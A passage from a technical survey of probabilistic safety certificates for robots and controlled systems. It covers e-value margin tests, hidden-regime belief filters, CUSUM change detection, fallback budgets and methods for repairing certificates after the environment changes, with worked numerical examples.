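To test a margin, the method bets against the hypothesis that its exceedance risk has been at least α at every step, where α is somewhat below α₀. The evidence Q starts at 1. After each step,

Q_{k+1} = Q_k(1 + λ(α − Z_k)),

where Z_k is 1 if the loss exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 1 whatever happened before, so Q is a supermartingale. Its value at any step is an e-value, which means a non-negative measure of evidence whose expectation is at most 1 under the hypothesis.

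By Ville's inequality, the probability under the hypothesis that Q ever reaches 1/η is at most η. The proof is the same as for the danger score, with a growth constant of zero and 1/η as the unsafe level. Because the bound covers all times together, the method can check the evidence after every step without raising the chance of a false certificate. The observations do not have to be independent or stationary.

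Trakas and colleagues give an example with α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.05. A clean step, meaning one without an exceedance, multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 clean steps the evidence is 1.05⁶², just above the threshold of 20, and the method certifies the margin. One exceedance cancels the gain from about twelve clean steps. The largest permitted bet, λ = 1/0.9, needs only 29 clean steps, but a single exceedance then reduces the evidence to zero permanently. They therefore average the evidence from several bet sizes. They test many margins at once without a stricter threshold, because a larger margin always has at least as much evidence as a smaller one.

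### From a past step to the present

This test issues a certificate when it rejects the hypothesis that the risk was at least α at every step so far. The certificate therefore shows only that the risk was below α at some step, not which step that was or whether the risk is low now. In a simulation of daily stock losses, the method certified a margin of 0.023 on day 725, and the risk later rose above α again.

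To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume a limit on how much the risk can have risen. If s is any step of the test and t is the present, then

p_t(m) ≤ p_s(m) + L_x‖x_t − x_s‖ + L_u‖u_t − u_s‖ + Δ_t,

where p is the exceedance risk. The middle terms allow for a changed state and command, and Δ_t allows for drift in the disturbance law. If the law drifts by at most δ per step in total variation, Δ_t can be δ(t − s). The filter uses the margin only while the largest possible rise, over all steps s of the test, is at most α₀ − α. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the exceedance risk of the margin in use never goes above α₀, however long the run.

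The difference α₀ − α therefore determines how long the certificate lasts. With α₀ = 0.30, α = 0.25 and a drift of 0.0005 per step, the certificate expires at the latest 100 steps after its test began, even if the state and command stay the same. The designer has to supply the drift limit, which data alone rarely provide. Trakas and colleagues show how to compute this limit from a bound on how fast the probability density changes at each point.

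The method replaces expired certificates by running new tests. It starts a test for every margin every K steps and lets unfinished tests continue. To keep the total chance of a false certificate below η, it gives each new test a smaller share of η, so later tests need more evidence. For η = 0.20, the evidence threshold is about 10 for the first test, 38 for the second and 280 for the sixth.

Strict risk limits permit little drift. Even with the largest bet and no exceedances, a single test at η = 5% takes about 3/α steps. The law may drift by at most α₀ − α in that time, or α(α₀ − α)/3 per step. This bound is largest at α = α₀/2, where it equals α₀²/12. A limit of 0.30 therefore allows a drift of roughly 0.0075 per step. The earlier recorded-data method needed a one-step risk of 0.256% for a 95% guarantee over the cart's twenty steps. At that limit, a test takes about 2,300 steps without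 an exceedance, and the law may drift by only half a millionth per step.

### The maze experiment

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that drives through a nine-metre maze with walls and cones. The robot moves in steps of 0.2 seconds, and at each step the disturbance displaces it in a random direction by a distance from either a small range, 0 to 5 mm, or a large one, 5 to 10 mm. The probability of the large range oscillates slowly as ½(1 + sin(2δk)), with δ = 0.0005.

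They compared it with two methods that adjust the margin after every step. Both come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past prediction errors to set a bound on the next one. Quantile tracking changes the margin q directly:

q_{k+1} = q_k + κ(Z_k − α₀).

The margin rises after an exceedance and falls otherwise. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts a target level this way and sets the margin to the matching quantile of the last 500 losses.

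Quantile tracking has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the disturbances. Adding up its updates over T steps shows that the share of steps with an exceedance is exactly

α₀ + (q_T − q_0)/(κT).

Since q stays bounded, this share approaches α₀ in the long run, but it is an average over time. Suppose 30 of 100 steps are stormy, and the loss exceeds the margin at every stormy step and at no calm one. The average is then 30%, as intended, but the risk in a storm is 100%. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write that adaptive conformal prediction "generally fails to provide probabilistic control guarantees". Their own method also carries a guarantee forward by limiting how far the error distribution can shift, but the shift they consider comes from updating the controller, not from a change in the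 environment.

The table shows the maze results for α₀ = 0.30, α = 0.25, η = 0.20 and a new test every 50 steps, with 200 runs per method. The first column is the average margin as a share of the fallback. The second is the average share of steps at which h fell by more than γ allows, which does not necessarily mean a collision. The third is the share of runs in which the exceedance risk of the margin in use passed 30% at least once.

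| Method | Average margin | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs that passed the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin only | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, loosest limit on the rise in risk | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, tightest limit on the rise in risk | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0% |

With the tightest risk limit, the e-value method used almost the same average margin as quantile tracking and finished the maze in 51.3 seconds, compared with 51.2 for quantile tracking and 54.4 for the fallback margin. No run with e-values exceeded the risk limit or ended in a collision.

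The third column partly reflects the methods' different aims. A method that steers its average towards 30% will be above 30% some of the time, and with quantile tracking the highest risk in a run averaged 34%. The e-value method was also given more information: a correct limit on the drift, the random direction of the disturbance and the positions of the obstacles.

The drift in the experiment was very mild. A full oscillation took about 6,300 steps, or 21 minutes, while a run lasted less than a minute. During a run, the probability of a large displacement rose only from 50% to about 63%.

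At a 30% limit, a fixed margin would have done about as well as the e-value method. When the robot is near a wall, a displacement of size A causes a loss above m only if its direction is within arccos(m/A) of straight towards the wall, which has probability arccos(m/A)/π. Even if every displacement were the full 10 mm, a 6 mm margin would give a risk of 29.5%, and the risk is lower near a cone. A fixed margin of 0.60 times the fallback therefore keeps the risk within the limit for any distribution of sizes, without any data. The exception is where two obstacles are about equally close, but there the e-value method also returns to the fallback. Across the five published settings, the tightest version of the method used average margins of 0.52 to 0.61, and the other three versions used 0.62 to 1.00. The comparison did not include a fixed margin like this one. Tests on data are more useful at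 stricter limits, because geometry alone allows less reduction in the margin. For a 10% limit, the fixed margin would have to be 0.95.

#### Faster drift

In another experiment, with α = 0.20, Trakas and colleagues made the drift ten times faster, at 0.005 per step. One version of the method, whose margin had averaged 0.62 under the slow drift, now used the fallback almost all the time, and its average margin rounded to 1.00. This happened because the published settings permit a rise in risk of 0.10, so a certificate expires at most 20 steps after its test begins. The first test needs at least 18 clean steps and every later one at least 26, so any certificate from a later test would expire before the method could issue it.

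They also tried ignoring the possible rise in risk, so that certificates never expired. Under the fast drift, the average margin fell to 0.66, but 12% of runs exceeded the 30% limit. Counting a quarter of the calculated rise gave a margin of 0.83, and 1.5% of runs exceeded the limit. The full calculation is thus quite cautious in this maze, but only it comes with a proof.

### How soon the safety bound is empty

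A limit on the risk at each step is not yet a limit on the risk of a whole run. Trakas and colleagues derive one. No test can finish in the first n_0 steps, so the filter uses the fallback and the system stays safe. After that, each step has an exceedance risk of at most α₀, unless a certificate was false. The probability of leaving the safe set within T > n_0 steps is therefore at most

η + 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T − n_0).

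With α₀ = 0.30 and η = 0.20, the bound is 50% one step after n_0, rises to 71%, 86% and 96% over the next three steps, and exceeds 100% at the fifth. In the maze setting from the table, n_0 is 7, so the bound is uninformative after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds into a run of about 51 seconds. Reducing η to 0.025 only delays this to the eleventh step after n_0.

The bound is loose because it treats every exceedance as an exit from the safe set, and almost all exceedances in the simulations were harmless. But a proof for the whole run would need a much stricter limit per step. For a total risk of 5% over the maze run's roughly 256 steps, with half reserved for false certificates, α₀ would have to be about 0.01%. A test would then need at least 37,000 steps without an exceedance, so the robot would complete the run on the fallback margin.

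### Drift bounds and abrupt switches

A drift limit must hold at every step, including the step when a storm begins. The total variation distance from the cart's calm Gaussian law is 0.80 for the severe storm (standard deviation 1) and 0.48 for the milder storm (standard deviation 0.3). If the severe storm can start at any step, the drift limit must be at least 0.80 per step, and the summed distance exceeds 1 after two stormy steps.

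The e-value method has the same difficulty. In the maze, a switch from the small range of displacements to the large one moves their distribution by a distance of 1. If this switch could happen at any moment, even the tightest version must allow for risk to rise by at least 14 percentage points for every margin it tests. The five published settings permit a rise of only 5 or 10 points, so the robot would always use the fallback.

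Suppose instead that the designer assumes a drift of 0.0005 and the switch happens anyway. Near a wall, a 3 mm margin has an exceedance risk of 8.5% while all displacements are small and 36% once they are all large, which is above the 30% limit. With a permitted rise of 0.10, the old certificate can remain in use until 200 steps (40 seconds) after its test began. Losses observed after the switch do not cancel the certificate, because a test stops once it has issued one. A separate change detector could withdraw the margin sooner, but it would also take time to detect the switch.

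## Hidden regimes and the cost of detecting a switch late

A certificate that depends on the regime is useful only to someone who knows the current regime, and a fallback helps only if it takes over in time. Both depend on how the controller learns of a switch, and there are three cases:

- The controller observes the regime before it acts, for example through a wind gauge upwind of the vehicle. Lavaei and Frazzoli's certificates assume this.
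- The controller observes the regime with error. Its sensor may miss a storm, report it late or report one that isn't there.
- The controller has no sensor for the regime and has to infer it from the system's motion.

The cart is in the last of these situations. Its controller can compute each push from two successive positions, since w_k = x_{k+1} − 0.5x_k, and a few large pushes suggest a storm. Herzallah and Lowe's *PMAC* uses this kind of inference for plants that switch abruptly. A neural network weights several models of the plant by their prediction errors, and the controller acts on the most probable one. That choice ignores the remaining probability that another regime holds, but a safety proof must account for it.

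### The belief about the regime

Let b be the probability that the coming step is stormy, given every push so far. This is the controller's belief. When the push w arrives, Bayes' rule turns b into

b⁺ = b·f₁(w)/(b·f₁(w) + (1 − b)·f₀(w)),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of a push in calm weather and in a storm. The weather may change before the next step, so the belief for that step is

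b′ = 0.9b⁺ + (1 − b⁺)/190,

with the transition probabilities of the earlier Markov chain. Repeating these two calculations at every step gives the Bayesian filter for a hidden Markov regime.

Suppose we know the weather has been calm until now, so b = 1/190, or 0.5%, and storms are severe, with pushes that have a standard deviation of 1. A push of 0.3 arrives. Its density is 0.044 in calm weather and 0.381 in a storm, so the odds of a storm rise by a factor of 8.6 and b⁺ is 4.4%, as is the belief for the next step. If the next push is 0.4, the odds rise by another factor of 275, and b⁺ reaches 93%.

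To include a sensor in the same calculation, the filter multiplies each regime's density by the probability of the sensor's reading in that regime. A perfect sensor makes one of the two products zero.

If the controller ignores the belief, the certificates V_i(x) for Markov jump systems are still enough, and the bound is their average weighted by the belief. For the cart, the certificate x² + s_i(n) gave a bound of 19% for a twenty-step run that starts in calm weather. With a belief of 4.4% that the first step is stormy, the bound from the middle of the track is 29%.

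A controller that reacts to the belief needs a different certificate. Two carts at the same position in the same weather may hold different beliefs and so receive different commands, which makes their risks differ. The pair (x, b) is Markov, because b summarises everything that past pushes reveal about the regime. The certificate is therefore a function V(x, b) with

(1 − b)E₀[V(x′, b′)] + bE₁[V(x′, b′)] ≤ V(x, b) + c

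at every safe x and every b between 0 and 1. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, list several earlier papers that build barrier certificates on beliefs.

With a known regime, the cart needed 800 cells, 400 for each of the two regimes. When the regime is hidden, the belief replaces it, and the belief is continuous. If the verifier divides the belief into 400 intervals too, the cart needs 400 × 400 = 160,000 cells. With M regimes, the belief has M − 1 coordinates. The filter is also steep in places, as the jump from 4% to 93% shows, and a verifier that bounds V over whole cells would need small cells there.

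All this assumes that the filter uses the correct densities and transition probabilities. If they are wrong, b is no longer the true probability of a storm. A proof can then treat b as part of the controller's memory and track it together with the position and the true regime. This still requires bounds on the true switching law.

### Quickest change detection

A filter needs to know how often storms begin. Quickest change detection does without this. It assumes that the law of the observations changes once, at an unknown time, from a known f₀ to a known f₁. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It keeps a running total,

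S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + log(f₁(w_k)/f₀(w_k))),

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. For the cart and the severe storm, the logarithm is 49.5w² − 2.30, so a push larger than about 0.22 raises the total and a smaller one lowers it. Because the total can't go below zero, a long calm spell doesn't build up credit that a storm would have to use up first.

A detector's false-alarm rate is usually given as the mean number of steps to an alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number of steps between the switch and the alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) distinguishes two definitions of the worst-case delay. Both take the least favourable switching time, but Lorden's also takes the least favourable observations before the switch, while Pollak's averages over those observations.

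Gary Lorden developed much of his early theory in collaboration with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. His lower bound on the delay leads to the approximation

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms)/D,

where D is the average of log(f₁(w)/f₀(w)) after the switch. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one observation provides, in units called nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula simply: a limit of one false alarm in γ steps requires log γ nats of evidence, and each observation after the switch supplies D of them on average.

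CUSUM attains this delay in the limit of rare false alarms. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal under Lorden's definition, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. Therefore, no detector can beat it in the worst case when f₀ and f₁ are known and the observations are independent.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the detection threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so going from one false alarm in 10,000 steps to one in a million makes the delay only 50% longer.

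### Violent storms and faint ones

For two Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations σ₀ before the switch and σ₁ after it,

D = log(σ₀/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the cart's operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps, or about a 0.2% chance of one in a twenty-step run. The test then needs log 10,000 = 9.2 nats of evidence.

When the standard deviation jumps from 0.1 to 1, D is 47 nats, so a single observation is usually enough to detect the switch. But that observation is the push itself, which the detector receives only after the push has acted on the system. The probability of failure on the first storm step is at least 4.55% under any controller.

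When the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.15, D is only 0.22 nats and the delay is about 42 steps, more than twice the length of the mission. To cut the delay to ten steps, the operator would have to accept a false alarm about every nine steps. However, this rise is much less dangerous. If it lasts for the whole run, the certificate's bound goes from 5% to 11%. It is simpler to certify the controller for a standard deviation of 0.15 from the start and do without the detector.

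The 42-step delay comes from a threshold of 9.2, which guarantees the false-alarm limit but is higher than necessary. Standard corrections to the formula give a threshold of about 6.4 for exactly one false alarm in 10,000 steps. This reduces the delay to about 30 steps, which is still longer than the mission.

These delays also assume that the designer knows the new law. A test tuned to the severe storm would typically take hundreds of steps to raise an alarm in the faint one, because its total falls by 1.2 per step on average when the standard deviation is 0.15. Running one test for each plausible storm solves this, but their false alarms add up. The e-value tests for gradual drift do not need the new law, but they certify a margin rather than detect a switch.

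A dangerous regime can be hard to detect when the danger comes from rare events. Suppose the disturbance is zero except for gusts of ±2, which occur in 0.25% of calm steps and 2.25% of storm steps. D is then 0.03 nats, and the detection delay is about 310 steps. Even that figure is too optimistic, because only a gust is evidence of a storm, and the first gust throws the cart off the track.

### A budget for certificate, monitor and fallback

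One supermartingale argument covers failures of a monitored system that occur before the switch, during the detection delay or after the fallback takes over.

Suppose the regime switches once. The expected danger score rises by at most c₀ per step before the switch, c₁ per step during the delay and c_F per step under the fallback. The fallback may have its own certificate, so the score may jump by up to j when it takes over. Both certificates are at least C at every unsafe state. The alarm depends only on earlier pushes, so line (★) holds at each step with the constant for that step. Adding up the expected rises, as in the original proof, gives

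P(failure) ≤ (B(x_0) + n₀c₀ + d·c₁ + j + n_F·c_F)/C,

where n₀, d and n_F are the average numbers of steps before the switch, during the delay and under the fallback. A false alarm skips the delay, so the bound covers it too if the fallback's certificate also holds in calm weather.

Suppose the cart's fallback is a brake that clamps the cart to the track wherever it stands. The fallback can't be another controller, because the severe storm is dangerous under all of them. With the brake, c_F and j are zero, and the bound is at most (20 × 0.01 + d·σ₁²)/4. The table uses a CUSUM test with a threshold of 9.2 for each storm.

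| New standard deviation | Nats per step | Delay by the formula | Average delay of the test | Bound without monitor | Bound with monitor and brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.22 | 42 steps | 42 steps | 11% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.2 steps | about 5 steps | 45% | 16% |
| 1 | 47 | 0.2 steps | about 1.5 steps | none | 44% |

The formula underestimates the delay for the two stronger storms because one big push may supply far more than the 9.2 nats of evidence needed, and the excess doesn't shorten the delay. The monitor helps most with the middle storm, which is dangerous enough to matter but leaves time to react.

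For the severe storm with Gaussian noise, a direct calculation gives a better result than the certificate. A push of more than 0.48 sets off the alarm at once, and 63% of storm pushes are that large. If the storm starts while the cart is near the middle, the risk is about 7% with the monitor, compared with 75% over twenty storm steps without it. The first push accounts for 4.55 percentage points of the 7%. If the brake needs one extra step to engage, the risk doubles to about 14%.

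A sensor that reports the regime before each push would eliminate this risk. A sensor that missed a tenth of storm steps at random and almost never gave a false alarm would leave a risk of about 0.5%, with the CUSUM test as a backup. For violent storms, a fairly good sensor would therefore reduce the risk much more than a perfect analysis of the cart's motion.

The monitor also requires a stronger assumption than the certificate does. With B(x) = x², the constants c₀ and c₁ depend only on the mean and variance of the noise, but d depends on its full distribution in both regimes. If the noise consists of rare gusts with the same variances, the delays in the table and the bounds in the last column are wrong.

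### Whether the fallback can still recover

The budget is valid only if the fallback can recover from whatever state the system is in after the delay. The cart's brake meets this condition because it is assumed to work anywhere on the track.

Suppose the brake worked only within a distance of 1 from the middle. One push from the severe storm would send 4.6% of carts starting in the middle off the track and leave another 27% on the track but beyond the brake's range. The positions beyond the brake's range would need a score of C in the proof, as if the cart had already failed, and the jump j would then be too large for a useful bound.

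For a vehicle, the time available to detect a switch can be very short. On the slipperiest road considered earlier, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 100 metres to stop. If ice begins when an obstacle is 110 metres ahead, the driver or controller has half a second to notice before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

#### A quadrotor and a fan

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early system of this type. It treats safety as a game against the worst disturbance within some bound. Solving the game gives a set of safe states and a safe controller that keeps the system in that set. A learning controller may do anything inside the set, and the safe controller takes over at the edge.

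This guarantee fails if the real disturbance exceeds the bound, so the method also checks the bound during flight. A Gaussian process, a statistical model for unknown functions, estimates the disturbance at each state from flight data. After each measurement, the program computes the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even in the middle of the safe set.

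They tested the check on a small quadrotor that was learning to follow a slowly rising and falling path. The bound allowed for unmodelled accelerations of up to 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the quadrotor. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With the check, it detected the airflow and stayed away from the affected region for the rest of the flight.

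The result shows that a quick check can prevent crashes, but it depended on the position of the fan. The airflow was strongest near the floor, so climbing took the quadrotor away from both the ground and the disturbance. In a storm that filled the whole space, climbing would not take it out of the disturbance. The safe controller was also derived from the same disturbance bound that had just failed the check.

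The version of the method that Fisac and colleagues flew guarantees only that, with at least the threshold probability, the safe controller doesn't reduce the computed safety margin at the current state. A stronger version accounts for the disturbance over a whole surface around the unsafe region and can guarantee safety for all time with a stated probability, but the numerical methods they had could handle only about 25 sample points at once. They warn that a late intervention can lose every guarantee if the system has already entered a region where the model is consistently wrong.

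#### Planning for a late alarm

*Feasibility-Guided Safety-Aware Model Predictive Control for Jump Markov Linear Systems* (Laouar, Ho and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller designed to allow for late detection of a regime switch. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. Here the planner computes one future path for each regime and requires every path to satisfy a barrier condition. It must use the same commands in all regimes for the first h steps, called the consensus horizon. Those commands are safe whichever regime holds, provided the regime doesn't change within the plan, so the controller can use them before the regime has been identified.

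A long consensus horizon protects against a long detection delay, but it may leave no feasible plan. In an example from Laouar and colleagues, a six-rotor drone near the wall of a mineshaft may have no single sequence of commands that is safe both with all rotors working and after any one has failed. A short horizon is easier to satisfy, but the plan's first command may take the drone to a state with no safe plan. Their method therefore searches at every step for the longest feasible horizon.

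They tested the planner in simulations of the drone and of a spacecraft approaching a satellite, varying the switching times and detection delays. The table gives the share of successful trials.

| Planner | Spacecraft, 336 trials | Drone, 108 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the most likely regime only | 19% | 54% |
| Same command in all regimes for one step | 56% | 37% |
| Same commands for the whole plan | 68% | 19% |
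| Longest feasible consensus horizon | 100% | 100% |

Full caution was the best of the three simpler planners for the spacecraft and the worst for the drone, so no fixed horizon suits both. A 100% success rate on chosen test cases is not a probabilistic guarantee. The motion model has no random disturbance, and the detection delay was set as a simulation input rather than produced by a real filter. There is also no proof that a feasible plan will always exist at the next step.

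The drone's planner was also too slow, computing about 11 commands per second on average when the simulated time step of 0.05 seconds requires 20. On that computer, the search itself would have added to the delay.

### When the logs omit the regime

A hidden regime can mislead a designer before the system runs. Jing and Nakahira study logs from drivers who could see how slippery the road was, but no sensor recorded it. Careful drivers accelerate mostly on dry roads, so acceleration looks safer in the logs than it is.

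Their smallest example has two road conditions, each with probability 1/2, and an action that is always safe in the first and safe with probability 0.1 in the second. The drivers in the log take this action only in the first condition, so its recorded safety rate is 100%. A controller that can't see the condition takes it in both, and is safe with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. More data of the same kind would not correct the estimate, because the error comes from how the drivers chose their actions.

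Jing and Nakahira correct it with causal reinforcement learning, which estimates the effect of an action when an unrecorded variable influenced both the action and its outcome. One version uses a mediator, a recorded quantity through which the action has its whole effect. For example, brake pressure could mediate the pedal's effect on the car's speed. The road condition influences how hard a driver brakes and how well the car slows down, but not how much pressure a given pedal position produces. This version separately estimates how the action changes the mediator and how the mediator changes the next state, then combines the two estimates.

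The result is a function Q(x, u), the probability of staying safe until the horizon if the controller takes action u now and follows a fixed baseline policy afterwards. The certificate allows an action only if its Q is at least the average Q of the baseline's actions. The best action always meets this condition, so at least one action is always allowed. Under this rule, the expected probability of staying safe never falls. If it starts above 1 − ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the supermartingale argument again, with the risk as the danger score and a growth constant of zero.

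Jing and Nakahira tested the method on a simulated car that had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps on a road whose slipperiness was hidden, with a required safety probability of 80%. Their controller met the requirement, while a barrier-function controller that relied on the uncorrected logs did not. However, they gave their own controller an unbiased Q instead of estimating it from the logs. The experiment confirms that biased statistics can invalidate a certificate but does not test how well the correction works on real data.

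The theorem also assumes that, given the visible state, the hidden variable is independent of the past. This allows the slipperiness to depend on where the car is, but a storm that lasts ten steps breaks the assumption, because earlier pushes then help predict the next one. Adding the belief b to the visible state would restore the independence. But computing b requires the disturbance law in each regime, and logs that omit the regime may not be enough to identify those laws.

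## Repairing certificates and adapting controllers after a change

An alarm tells the operator that conditions have changed, but the old certificate still describes the old ones. There are three ways to respond:

- keep the controller and work out what guarantee remains;
- repair the certificate where the change has broken it, and the controller too if necessary;
- let the controller adapt to the new conditions.

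The right option depends on the change. If the standard deviation of the cart's noise rises to 0.15, recomputing the bound gives 11%, and the cart can continue as before. If an obstacle appears on the track, the danger score has to rise around it. If a steady side wind sets in, a controller that measures the wind and cancels it can return the cart to the middle.

### Recomputing the guarantee

When the designer knows the new disturbance law, checking the old certificate against it can take little computation. The verifier from the first section weights the highest score in each cell of disturbances by the cell's probability. These scores depend on the plant and the networks, but not on the disturbance law. A verifier that had stored them could test a new law by recomputing only the weighted sums, provided that the old cells cover every disturbance the new law can produce. With a million grid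 points and 144 cells, the starting settings in the experiments of *VeRecycle*, it would store 144 million numbers, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. This shortcut is an inference from the form of the check, not a published method.

*VeRecycle* itself needs less information. It assumes that the dynamics have changed only in a known set of states, and makes no assumption about how. It starts from a reach-avoid certificate V for success probability ρ, which is at most 1 at the initial states and at least 1/(1−ρ) at the unsafe ones. Let m be the lowest value of V on the changed set. If m is at least 1, the old certificate still proves a success probability of

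ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

The proof treats the changed set as if it were unsafe. ρ′ is chosen so that V is at least 1/(1−ρ′) everywhere on that set, and a certificate does not have to decrease in expectation at states where its value is that high. At every other state, the dynamics are unchanged. The expected value of V after one step depends only on the dynamics at the current state, so it is also unchanged there, even if the step may lead into the changed set. The conditions on the initial and unsafe states still hold because ρ′ is no larger than ρ.

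No higher probability can be proved with this certificate for every possible change, because the changed states might trap the system. The expected score cannot fall at a trapped state, so the lowest-scoring one must already score at least 1/(1−ρ′). This second half of the proof does not account for the target, where the score never has to fall. A change confined to the target does not weaken the guarantee, but the formula can wrongly imply that no guarantee is possible. Removing the target states from the changed set before applying the formula fixes this.

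The worked example is a robot in a warehouse whose rooms form a three-by-three grid. One of its neural controllers takes it from room 4 to room 5 with a certified success probability of 0.88. Then a water spill makes room 2, next to room 5, unsafe. The robot rarely strays there, but in parts of the room the certificate's score is well below the level required of unsafe states, 1/0.12 ≈ 8.3. The reclaimed probability is 0.70, which corresponds to a lowest score of about 3.3 in room 2.

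For longer missions, the robot runs several controllers in sequence. Its original route from room 0 to room 8 led through room 2, so the guarantee for that route falls to zero. A shortest-path search over the reclaimed probabilities finds another route, through rooms 3, 4 and 7, without retraining any network. The guarantee for this route is 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 34%.

Training and verifying a new certificate from scratch, with the changed room counted as unsafe, took 919 seconds on average. *VeRecycle* reduced the computing time by three orders of magnitude because it only has to find a lower bound for V on the changed set, which it does by interval propagation. Over seven changed rooms, its guarantee for the whole mission averaged 0.38, compared with 0.20 for certificates trained from scratch and 0.42 for certificates trained further from the old ones. Training from scratch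 did worse than reusing the old certificate because training is difficult, since a perfect search would always find a certificate at least as good as the existing one.

The same idea works for the cart. Suppose the track ices over beyond |x| = 1, and anything may happen there. Counting the first entry onto the ice as a failure lowers C from 4 to 1, so the bound on the probability of failure rises from 5% to 20%. If the ice begins at 1.5, the bound is 0.2/2.25, or 8.9%. If it begins at 0.4, C is 0.16 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 1. The argument stops at the first entry, so it still holds if the ice melts and refreezes at random during the run. The method therefore covers any regime switching that is confined to a known region.

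The method formally covers a storm that makes the noise ten times as large, since this amounts to replacing f(x, u, w) with f(x, u, 10w) and keeping the distribution of w the same. But this replacement changes the dynamics at every state, including the initial states, where V is at most 1. So m is at most 1, and the reclaimed probability is at most zero.

If the storm's law is known, the changed set could shrink to the states where the certificate's inequality fails under that law, and the proof would still hold. This is of limited help for the cart in the milder storm, because those states are within 0.33 of the middle, where the run begins and the score is lowest. A storm tends to break a certificate where the system spends most of its time, because the controller has little left to correct there and the inequality has the least slack. The method suits a spill or a gusty gap between two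 buildings that the robot can usually avoid, but the designer has to treat a storm as a regime with its own growth constant.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, go further and change the certificate itself, but only near a new obstacle, such as a rockfall in a mine that a robot inspects daily. The dynamics stay the same and contain no random disturbance, so the certificate proves that the system never fails, without using probabilities.

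Like the noise-free barrier functions on graphs, the original certificate B is at most zero at the initial states and positive at the unsafe ones. One step after state x, its value is at most λB(x), with λ between 0 and 1. After the obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and searches for a second function, B_new, that is valid inside the box. The old controller and certificate still apply outside the box.

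The two certificates have to agree where the system crosses the border of the box. Lv and colleagues call these states the switching interface and require, for some scaling factor α > 0,

- on entry: α·max B_new(after) ≤ λ·min B(before);
- on exit: max B(after) ≤ αλ′·min B_new(before).

The maxima and minima run over all states just after or just before a crossing, and λ′ is the box's version of λ. This condition is stricter than necessary for safety. It would be enough for B_new to be at most zero wherever the system enters the box and for B to be at most zero wherever the system leaves it.

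The search for B_new has three stages, each requiring more computation than the one before. Stage I keeps the controller and every layer of an existing certificate network except the last unchanged. The conditions are then linear in the last layer's weights, so on a grid with Lipschitz margins they form a linear program, and a solver either finds weights that satisfy it or shows that it is infeasible. Stage II also adjusts the controller inside the box, using the remaining violation of the linear program as the training loss. Stage III trains a new controller and certificate for the box.

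Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated systems and added obstacles one after another. The table gives the times in seconds for the first three.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second | Repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| Benchmark B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
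| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

The repair succeeded for all five obstacles on all four systems, while full retraining did not finish within its two-hour limit for any later obstacle. The headline 17.3-fold speed-up is an average over the three cases in which retraining finished, where the speed-up ranged from 3.5-fold to 26-fold. After five obstacles, the controllers had lost an average of 16.2% of their original reward.

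Later repairs are faster because each one starts from the previous repaired certificate. On the mountain car and the pendulum, the first two stages failed every time when repairs started from the original certificate instead. At 0.6 times the default box size, no repair succeeded on these two systems, and at 1.4 times the method had to fall back on local retraining.

Even the quick repairs take longer than a moving vehicle can wait, and the first repair on the pendulum took more than 15 minutes. The method therefore assumes that the system can stop, or stay away from the obstacle, until the new proof is ready. If the obstacle stays, repairing the controller can take less computing time over many runs than using a shield, which checks every command during operation and overrides the unsafe ones. On benchmark B1 with three obstacles, 200 runs took 96 seconds of computing with a repaired controller,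 including the repair, and 573 seconds with a shield, which still failed in 3% of runs.

Extending this to random disturbances would require rechecking the states around the box, as well as replacing scores with expected scores. With Gaussian noise, the system has some chance of entering the box in one step from any state outside it, so the interface is no longer a thin border. The new obstacle also forces up the score inside the box, which raises the expected next score at the states around it, and their old inequalities may then fail. Similarly, raising the storm score in a Markov jump system means rechecking the calm one.

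### What an adaptive controller can cancel

Neither method so far changes how the controller responds to the weather. An adaptive controller estimates the disturbance while it runs and corrects for it. The cart can do this with almost no machinery, by subtracting the last push from its command:

u_k = −0.5x_k − w_{k−1}.

In the steady side wind of 0.8 from the third section, this holds the cart near the middle instead of at 1.6.

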